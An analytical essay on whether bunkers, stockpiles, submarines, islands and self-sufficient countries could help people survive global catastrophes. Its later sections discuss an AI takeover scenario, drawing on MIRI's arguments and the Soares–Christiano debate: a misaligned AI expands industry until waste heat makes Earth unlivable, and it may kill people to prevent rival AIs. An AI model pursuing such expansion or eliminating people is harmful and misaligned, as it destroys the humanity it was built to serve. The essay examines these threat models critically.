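Storing two years of food is easy, since the rice would fit in a cube about eight metres on a side. Even thirty years of rice would cost only a few million dollars, although spoilage more than doubles the amount needed over that time. A long stay is difficult mainly because medicines expire, machines wear out, and nobody stays healthy on rice alone. For a small group, storage by itself looks practical for a few years and doubtful beyond a decade or so.

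Growing part of its food could greatly reduce the amount the group had to store. If it grew half from the third year onwards, its thirty-year store would shrink from 6,600 tonnes to 3,500, ignoring spoilage. If it grew 90%, it would need about 1,050 tonnes. Once the light returned, 1,000 people would need around 110 hectares of grain at a modest yield of two tonnes per hectare, and more if the cold kept yields down.

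Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that feeding the United States on crops grown under artificial light would take almost seven times the country's electricity, before any losses. That rules out the method for a nation but not for a small refuge. American power stations generate about 1.4 kilowatts per person, so a refuge of 1,000 people would need about 10 kilowatts each, or 10 megawatts in total, which a small power plant could supply if it had fuel.

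To feed a whole country, Richards favours bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already grow them for animal feed. Growing enough to supply every calorie Americans need would take about 16% of the country's gas, 6% of its electricity and more than 700 factories costing some $530 billion. The factories would have to be running before food stocks ran out. With strict rationing, no grain for livestock and much less waste, American stocks would last 21 to 22 months from September, just before the main harvest, or almost 70 months from December. Richards concludes that there might be just enough time to get the factories running even in the worst case.

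This conclusion depends on the catastrophe destroying only farming. Richards assumes that nobody dies at first and that industry keeps working, though he also makes the pessimistic assumption that there is no foreign trade. An asteroid or a nuclear war would also damage the factories, pipelines and power lines. The bacteria are not a complete diet, so the country would also have to produce supplements.

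The United States is also unusually well stocked with food. Carl Shulman's *What to eat during impact winter* (2012) estimates that existing food worldwide could plausibly keep most people alive for a "year without agriculture". A repeat of Chicxulub would require much more food, because the cold could prevent harvests for years after the light returned. *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* recommends combining stockpiles, which work in almost any catastrophe but are expensive, with food made from fossil fuels or wood, which costs little beforehand but takes time to scale up.

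### Bunkers, submarines and islands

Like a natural refugium, a human refuge has to reduce the stress, supply food and water, hold enough people and outlast the danger, and its inhabitants need somewhere to go afterwards. A cellar might be enough against the heat pulse if the building overhead did not burn, since 30 centimetres of soil would have stopped nearly all the heat from any pulse proposed so far. Other dangers require more protection. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) uses the term "gold standard" for a refuge that is entirely independent of the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

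A self-sufficient refuge would have to get rid of its waste heat. Almost all the electricity it uses ends up as heat, so a bunker growing crops for 1,000 people would have to remove at least ten megawatts or gradually become too hot to live in. Baum and his co-authors suggest piping the heat into running groundwater or building the refuge in ice. They also point out that making food chemically takes less energy than growing it, although people may not enjoy eating it.

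People must also be inside when the catastrophe starts. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) doubts that officials would reach government bunkers in time after a nuclear missile warning. Baum and colleagues therefore want refuges to be occupied continuously. Most survivors in ice age refugia also seem to have been there from the start.

Few existing shelters could support people through an impact winter. According to Beckstead, Switzerland's public bunkers hold food for four and a half months, and shelters built by Vivos, an American company, are meant to hold enough for a year. Another company, Radius, advertises shelters for six months to five years. Nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, but their food runs out long before their reactor fuel.

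Turchin and Green propose converting old missile submarines into refuges. An American Ohio-class submarine has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 1,416 tonnes in total. The same weight of supplies would last the crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day, but this calculation ignores volume. Each missile is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so the space they occupy would hold only about 900 tonnes of something as bulky as rice. That would last just over three years at the same rate. A crew willing to live mainly on rice could make it last for decades, but Turchin and Green think the submarine could operate for only about five years without an overhaul in port.

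Remote islands give little protection from a sudden, violent event, and an island in an impact winter would be as dark as anywhere else, but people can live on one for centuries. Turchin and Green conclude in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that islands suit long, weak catastrophes, while bunkers and submarines suit short, intense ones, and they suggest combining these refuges. Their best evidence for islands comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic, when New Caledonia and American Samoa imposed quarantines and had no deaths from the disease.

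One of their favourite sites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has fresh water, some 3,000 sheep, mountains high enough for people to escape a tsunami, and no airport through which an infection might arrive. About 45 people live there at a scientific station. But it has no large trees, so survivors could not build ships and might never leave.

Turchin and Green cite the Wrangel Island mammoths as evidence that islands work as refuges, but those mammoths died out without ever returning to the mainland, so they are also evidence of the dangers of isolation.

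### Are refuges worth building?

Beckstead accepts that a refuge could work but doubts it would often matter. A refuge makes a difference only if the catastrophe kills or disables nearly everyone outside and spares the people inside. He argues that most proposed catastrophes are either "overkill", such as a hostile AI that could find and kill any survivors, or "underkill", leaving so many people alive that a few more in a bunker would add little. More than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples already live isolated from most infections and without modern supplies. Human ancestors survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago without bunkers.

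He makes a partial exception for a catastrophe that ruins harvests. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food, but a secret, well-stocked one might escape the fighting over the remaining food. It might also be the only place with food, tools and skilled people already organised to work together. But he guesses that improving biosecurity or testing ways to produce food in an emergency would do more good.

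Turchin and Green reply that catastrophes in the range where refuges would help may be more common than Beckstead thinks. In their asteroid example, asteroids about 10 kilometres across are roughly 30 times rarer than those of 1 kilometre, and those of 100 kilometres are 30 times rarer again. Of impacts by these three sizes, about 97% would be too small for a refuge to matter, 3% would be in the useful range and 0.1% would kill everyone anyway. This is a good answer to the worry that a catastrophe would kill even the people in refuges, but it doesn't address the worry that it would be too small for refuges to matter, which is true of 97% of cases on their own figures. They also think engineered diseases are much more dangerous than Beckstead allows, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

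*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a paper on space settlements, offers a formula that would help to compare such proposals. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates the benefit of a refuge that is already working as:

reduction in extinction risk = chance that everyone outside dies × chance that the refuge lasts if they do

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise cause human extinction is 1 in 1,000 over a century. Turchin and Green guess that submarines would give humanity a 1% to 10% chance of survival, depending on the event. At 5%, submarines would reduce the risk of extinction over the century by 1 in 20,000. The chance that a refuge would work is easy to overestimate, because a refuge can run well for years on imported medicine and spare parts that would stop arriving in a catastrophe.

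### Whole countries as refuges

A country avoids some of these problems. It already has farms, doctors and millions of people, and nobody has to reach it in time. Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. They took each country's food production, reduced it by the crop losses in published simulations, and kept those that could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 island nations passed:

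| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | Production in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |

These figures are preliminary. Some changed when the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2022, but its main conclusions did not. They are also based on the assumption that farmers still have fuel and that the food reaches everyone. A closer examination of New Zealand in the study found that it depends on foreign trade for refined fuel and for parts it cannot make. Without trade, the study suggests, the country could fall back to an eighteenth-century standard of farming and still grow more than enough food.

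The result does not automatically apply to an impact winter. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C, and crop yields could fall by 8% to 61% depending on the scenario. An impact like Chicxulub would cause far more cooling, and no crop could grow outdoors while the darkness lasted. Australia would then have to live on stored food. One normal year's output could feed its people for almost six years, but only if the asteroid struck before they had exported most of it or fed it to animals.

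Covid-19 was a milder test of refuges. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who argue that China and Western Australia were successful refuges for the pandemic's first two years. Neither is an island, so controlling movement can matter as much as remoteness. Because goods kept crossing their borders throughout, these cases provide good evidence about quarantine but almost none about self-sufficiency.

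In *No Place to Hide?*, the newest review, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, asteroids, power failures and pandemics, and concluded that no place on Earth is resilient to all of them. Australia fares best, but even it would need continued trade. Protections against different catastrophes also conflict. Isolation keeps out disease but also cuts off supplies, and a digital power grid that makes a country rich exposes it to cyberattack.

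Australia's lead is less secure than the number of documents suggests. Jehn and colleagues counted how often sources named a country as resilient or described features that fit it, so frequently studied countries tend to score well. They call the country results illustrative, not a ranking. Boyd co-wrote both studies, and the review draws on the earlier one, so neither independently confirms the other.

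### The smallest population that could recover

Estimates of the number of people needed run from about 50 to 14,000. They differ mainly because they answer different questions.

The lowest figures concern inbreeding. Under the "50/500 rule" that conservation biologists often use, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding (The Conversation) and 500 to keep enough genetic variation for future evolution. Effective population size counts breeding individuals under ideal conditions, so the real population has to be larger. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated Neanderthal groups of 50 to 5,000 and found that, with the harm from inbreeding measured in modern humans, only groups of 50 were at risk of extinction. However, the study ran each setting only ten times, and a group with a 5% risk of extinction would survive all ten runs about 60%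 of the time.

Other low figures come from plans for space travel. The researcher Marin calculated that 98 people could found a healthy population at the star Proxima Centauri. According to Live Science, they would have to be 49 unrelated couples, and someone would have to monitor and restrict who had children with whom. A follow-up study by Marin's team found 500 safer. The anthropologist Cameron Smith put the minimum at 14,000. He told NBC News, in *How many humans would it take to keep our species alive?*, that genetic minimums leave out "real-world concerns", and he based his own figure on how actual populations live. Many hunter-gatherers live in groups of about 100, but they have children with people from neighbouring groups, which a single refuge would not have.

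A third approach is to estimate how many workers a settlement needs. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) reports that Jean-Marc Salotti estimated the labour a self-sufficient settlement needs for food, energy, industry, building and social life, and arrived at 110 people. This is close to Marin's 98 only by coincidence, since Marin's figure is based on genes and Salotti's on working hours. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, also uses a figure of 100, but he thinks so few people could not run any industry and might have to start again as hunters and gatherers.

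Some large figures for the minimum population needed to survive are assumptions. *Living on the edge*, another model of Neanderthals, counts a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, a threshold taken from ecological studies of other species. Yet genetic evidence suggests that groups of around 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. This evidence is encouraging but biased towards successful groups, because those that failed left no descendants for geneticists to study.

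A small group also has to grow to avoid losing much of its genetic variation. By the formula used earlier for mammoths, a population of 98 breeding adults would keep 99.5% of its variation after one generation, but only about 81% if it stayed that size for a thousand years.

Random variation in births can also wipe out a small group. The replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman works for large populations, where chance differences between families average out. In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate a population needs once chance is included, which Ancient Origins gives as 2.7. In a simplified example, suppose 20 women each have an average of 1.05 daughters who grow up, with the number varying at random. The chance that all 20 female lines eventually die out is 14%. With an average of 1.3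 daughters, it falls to about 1 in 60,000.

A few hundred unrelated people, mostly young, would therefore probably have enough genetic diversity if their numbers soon grew. If they had to stay inside for thirty years, a woman who entered at 25 would leave at 55, past the usual childbearing age, so the group would need to have children early and raise them in the refuge. Preserving modern medicine and industry as well would take far more people, but nobody has a reliable figure.

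### A species can survive while almost everyone dies

A lineage counts as surviving a mass extinction even if nearly all its members die. If 1,000 people in a refuge outlived everyone else, humanity would count as a surviving lineage, as the night lizards do, although more than 99.9999% of people would be dead.

Human ancestors may have come close to extinction before. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* reports that a genetic study inferred the loss of about 98.7% of them around that time, though other scientists treat the finding with caution. Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* puts the effective population at about 1,280 for more than 100,000 years. If the study is right, a human lineage can survive with very few people, but this gives no reassurance that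 any particular person would survive a catastrophe.

Even the most promising refuge could support only a small fraction of people. In the worst nuclear winter that Boyd and Wilson considered, Australia could feed its own population and about 85 million others, together roughly 1.4% of humanity.

Whether this counts as success depends on what a refuge is for. Beckstead points out that refuges would be an expensive way to save individual lives but might be a cheap way to make future generations possible, so people who give great weight to those generations will value refuges more. Emergency food production could serve both aims. A country that could feed everyone without sunlight would save its present population and have enough survivors to keep its hospitals, schools and factories running.

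## Whether they could shelter people from a change that keeps intensifying

A bunker, an island or a stock of food can keep people alive through a catastrophe if conditions outside eventually improve. Some writers on AI expect a catastrophe in which conditions would keep getting worse. In their scenario, advanced AI expands industry until the planet becomes unlivable, and people die as a side effect.

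The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present training methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, so an AI far more capable than people would probably pursue goals in which human life has no value. Such an AI would not need to hate people to harm them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats their comparison with orangutans, which most people wish no harm, even though people clear their forests for the land. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect".

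MIRI's *The Problem* describes three routes to extinction. An AI might use up things people need, such as air, water and sunlight. It might kill people because they could build a rival AI. Or its machines might multiply so fast that their heat and waste make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to the book, adds that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers, or surround the Sun with collectors that leave little light for the Earth.

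Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless governments intervene. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put it between 0 and 10% by 2100. Kraus's (2025) main objection to the book is that its case for AI doom rests on three unsettled questions. Even someone who doubts the scenario can ask whether a refuge would help if it happened.

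### How fast industry could grow

Industry needs workers, whose number grows slowly. If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how fast factories, mines and power stations could make more of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this from input–output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. If 100 machines, with their share of the mines and power stations, could in a year make everything needed for another 100, industry would double every year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses such tables and estimates that industry would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. An interview published by Forethought, a research group, argues that annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back.

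The calculation gives a maximum for present production methods, and actual growth could be much slower. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. The research group Epoch AI finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. It cannot grow much faster until new factories open, and a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is 30 times current output, but only about five doublings away, and Epoch expects it to rise. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to very fast growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but also concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted. Annual doubling is therefore a serious possibility, but slower rates are also worth considering.

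### The argument against refuges

The argument combines this scenario with the evidence from past extinctions:

1. Past refugia worked because conditions outside became livable before the refuge failed.
2. An industrial expansion driven by AI would not reverse.
3. It would reach the places that once sheltered life, because industry uses rock, water, the seabed and polar land.
4. A small group of people could not adapt fast enough to keep up.

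If all of this is true, refuges only delay death, and how long they delay it depends mainly on how fast the stress grows.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use averages about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.8 °C, so today's waste heat warms it by 0.03 °C, far less than greenhouse gases do.

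Suppose people without a refuge could cope with 10 °C of average warming, roughly as much as the tropical sea warmed in Penn's simulation of the end-Permian extinction. Waste heat alone would cause that much warming if energy use grew 320-fold, which takes 8.3 doublings. In the duration model, each doubling of a refuge's protection adds one doubling time.

| Energy use doubles every | No refuge | Refuge that halves the warming | Refuge that cuts it to a quarter |
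|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly today's pace) | 250 years | 280 years | 310 years |
| 3 years (robot production today) | 25 years | 28 years | 31 years |
| 1 year (fully automated industry) | 8 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 2 weeks | 17 weeks | 19 weeks | 21 weeks |

At today's pace, doubling a refuge's protection buys a generation. If industry doubles every year, it buys one year.

For MIRI's "few months" to be right, industry would have to double about every two weeks from today's energy use (last row), some 26 times as fast as AI Frontiers estimates. MIRI envisions self-replicating machines that could be much smaller than a factory, and small things can double within hours, as bacteria do. But nobody has built an industry out of such machines. For anything like today's factories, a few years is a better-supported estimate than a few months.

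Anyone who waited for clear signs of overheating before building a refuge would also have little time left. If waste heat doubled every year, it would have warmed the planet by only 0.3 °C five years before the warming reached 10 °C.

These figures are rough. The sea warms slowly, which would delay the 10 °C warming by two or three years if energy use doubled annually, but burning fossil fuels would add much more warming through greenhouse gases. The table stops at a quarter because a moist atmosphere can radiate only so much heat to space. Waste heat would push the Earth past that limit at roughly 1,300 times today's energy use, two doublings after the 10 °C point. The seas would then keep warming until they boiled.

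### The end-Permian survivors

The lineages of *Lystrosaurus* and the other end-Permian survivors came through five million years of heat without any refuge that outlasted it, which seems to contradict the first premise. They survived because the heat levelled off and places nearer the poles stayed cool enough for animals to live and breed there for as long as necessary. If carbon dioxide had kept doubling, the polar regions would eventually have become too hot as well.

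A refuge can work if conditions outside improve, or if they stop getting worse while some places are still livable. If energy use levelled off at 100 times today's, waste heat would warm the planet by about 3 °C, and most places would remain livable. If it levelled off at 1,000 times today's, the warming would be about 30 °C, and a refuge would have to keep out two-thirds of that for inhabitants who could never leave.

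The end-Permian warming was also slower. Even if energy use kept doubling only every 30 years, the last 5 °C of the 10 °C would arrive in the final 30 years. The two pulses of the marine extinction were about 60,000 years apart, which gave populations far more time to move towards the poles.

### Growth that stops or leaves the Earth

No exponential growth continues forever, so the expansion must level off at some point, but people could die well before physical limits stop it. The Sun delivers about 170,000 trillion watts to the Earth, 8,500 times the world's energy use. Industry would take 13 doublings to match that, but its waste heat would warm the planet by 10 °C after only 8.3. The Forethought interview also argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier. If growth is to stop in time, the cause will more likely be regulation, a lack of demand or machines that work less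 well than their designers hoped.

Industry might instead move into space, where it could collect far more sunlight and spread its radiators over a much larger area. This is a good objection, because overheating would hamper the machines too. An AI that planned ahead might move most of its industry off the Earth before people were in danger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would start on Earth and leaving the planet's resources unused would slow it down.

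They also expect an AI in space to collect most of the Sun's light. People on Earth would then face something like an impact winter that never ended. Once stored food ran out, they would have to live on crops grown under artificial light, or on food made chemically, for as long as they had fuel. The Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave a gap in its collectors and lose very little light. But according to the supplement, collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, which would make it hard to keep a gap in line with the planet, and their infrared radiation could overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

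If the machines stopped, most of the warming from their waste heat would fade within decades, although greenhouse gases would last much longer. The second premise therefore depends on the AI staying in control and continuing to expand. If its industry collapsed or people regained control of it in time, the stress would pass and a well-stocked refuge could save its inhabitants.

### Rock, water and polar land

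Depth protects well against heat. If the ground surface went from 15 °C to 100 °C and stayed there, ground 30 metres down would take about eight years to warm by 10 °C, and ground 100 metres down about 90 years, assuming the diffusivity used earlier for wet ground. A deep bunker could therefore last much longer than the refuges in the table. Its inhabitants would still need air and food, and they would need the AI to leave the surrounding rock undisturbed. Once the surface was hotter than the bunker, they would also struggle to shed heat from their bodies and machines.

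The deep sea would shelter people for less time. It protected animals after the Chicxulub impact because deep water changes temperature slowly. Boiling away all the seas would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, and an industry that doubled every year from today's energy use would release that much in about 22 years, only 14 years after the 10 °C point. People on the surface would die long before the seas were gone, but people in a seabed refuge would not outlive them by much.

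Solar power would avoid most of the waste heat, because the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway, but it would need land. At 20% efficiency, panels on all the world's land would supply about 270 times today's energy use. An industry powered this way would run out of land after about eight doublings, almost the same as the limit from waste heat. Three doublings before that point, seven-eighths of the land would still be uncovered, and half would still be uncovered one doubling before it. If the industry doubled every year, a remote polar valley could seem safe until the last year or two.

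Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. The team studied how an AI might try to cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and found that it would be very hard, though not impossible. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people would move elsewhere, even to the poles if necessary. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident".

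This is good evidence that a very large disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. But the team examined deliberate attempts using known dangers, and an industry that keeps doubling is a different kind of threat. The team also concluded that sufficiently extreme warming would leave people nowhere to live, which would happen in the waste-heat example if growth continued for long enough. The main disagreement is over whether an AI could and would build an industry that large, which the RAND study does not settle.

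### Adaptation and the use of a delay

Human generations are too long for people to evolve as fast as this kind of warming requires. People can also adapt through technology, but whether that is enough depends on how fast energy use grows. Suppose better cooling and shelter raise the warming that people can tolerate by 2% a year. If energy use doubles every 30 years, the time until warming exceeds what people can tolerate rises from 250 years to about 1,750. If energy use doubles every year, the same improvement delays that point by three months.

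The fourth premise is therefore strong if growth is fast and weak if growth stays at today's pace. It is stronger still for a sealed refuge, because a thousand people cut off from the world's factories and universities would probably lose techniques faster than they invented new ones. The AI that MIRI imagines, by contrast, would at least equal a nation of brilliant scientists thinking 10,000 times as fast as people. It would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow it down.

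A delay could still help if someone used it to stop the expansion, but people inside a bunker are badly placed to do that. Governments have a much better chance before the expansion begins, while their armies, laboratories and power grids still work. MIRI therefore wants an international halt to the development of such AI, with an "off switch" prepared in advance. Vermeer rejects a halt because people would lose the benefits of AI, but he too recommends investing in safety research beforehand.

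*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, while chief scientist at OpenAI, planned a bunker for the day when machines became smarter than people and told staff they would need protection. A bunker might well protect researchers during a short conflict over the technology, but it would do much less against an expansion that continued after their food ran out.

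Extra years of life are worth something even if everyone eventually dies. A refuge that gave 1,000 people another 25 years would add 25,000 years of life. Delaying the catastrophe by a minute and a half for all eight billion people would add about as many.

### Whether an AI would spare people

People would not need refuges if the AI chose to keep the Earth livable. Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated whether it would in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues in the post that an AI with no concern for people would use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, since it would not have to choose between them.

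Christiano replied that Soares should compare the quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and other things most of them care about only a little.

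The energy an AI would need to spare people depends on how it does it. Eight billion human bodies use 800 billion watts, according to the supplement to the book, not counting the energy needed to grow their food. At 10 kilowatts per person, the earlier estimate for a refuge that grows crops indoors, the total is 80 trillion watts. This is about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output but four times the world's present energy use. It would be a negligible amount for an AI that had spread through the solar system but a large one for an AI still confined to the Earth.

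In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He argues that Arnault would refuse even though the sum is trivial. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who offers possible reasons for an AI to give up those resources, including some concern for the civilisation that created it and the prospect of trading with others who value human life. Many rich people do give away a larger share of their wealth than the $77 would be of Arnault's.

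Soares answered that his post was about an AI that did not care at all. He thought that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it fully safe, and that an AI with slight concern for something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred. He did not claim to be certain, though, and allowed that humanity might be left with a small future somewhere.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, and he thought the most likely reason was conflict between AIs. An AI that delayed for a month would fall behind its competitors. If industry doubles every year, a rival that did not wait would grow by 6% in that month. If it doubles every two weeks, the rival would more than quadruple in size. A single AI could safely wait, but one that was fighting an equal might not be able to.

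On the whole, Christiano makes a good case that an AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction, but this is a poor argument for refuges. An AI that wanted people to live could protect them far better than any bunker could, and an AI without that goal would have no reason to preserve the conditions a bunker depends on. Refuges would matter most between these extremes, for instance if the AI cared nothing for people but stopped expanding before the last livable places were gone.

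### Whether an AI would look for survivors

Night lizards may have lived through the Chicxulub impact under logs or in crevices, and nothing came looking for them afterwards. An AI might search for human survivors, and a refuge designed only to protect against heat or hunger would not protect them from that.

An AI that killed people only as a side effect would have no need to search for survivors. Vermeer's team concluded that human extinction would require an AI to pursue it as a goal and to keep acting after society had collapsed. On that view, isolated groups could survive the early stages of the AI's expansion, as long as their surroundings remained livable.

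Soares argues that an AI might make sure nobody survived because people who had built one powerful AI could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them indefinitely. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He thought killing people to prevent resistance was more plausible for a weak AI than for a very powerful one.

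A thousand people in a bunker, with no chip factories and no way to build them, would threaten an AI much less than the billions who existed before, so it might ignore them. But the equipment that would let them rebuild an industrial society would also make them more dangerous to the AI, so the refuges best prepared for recovery would be most at risk if it searched for survivors.
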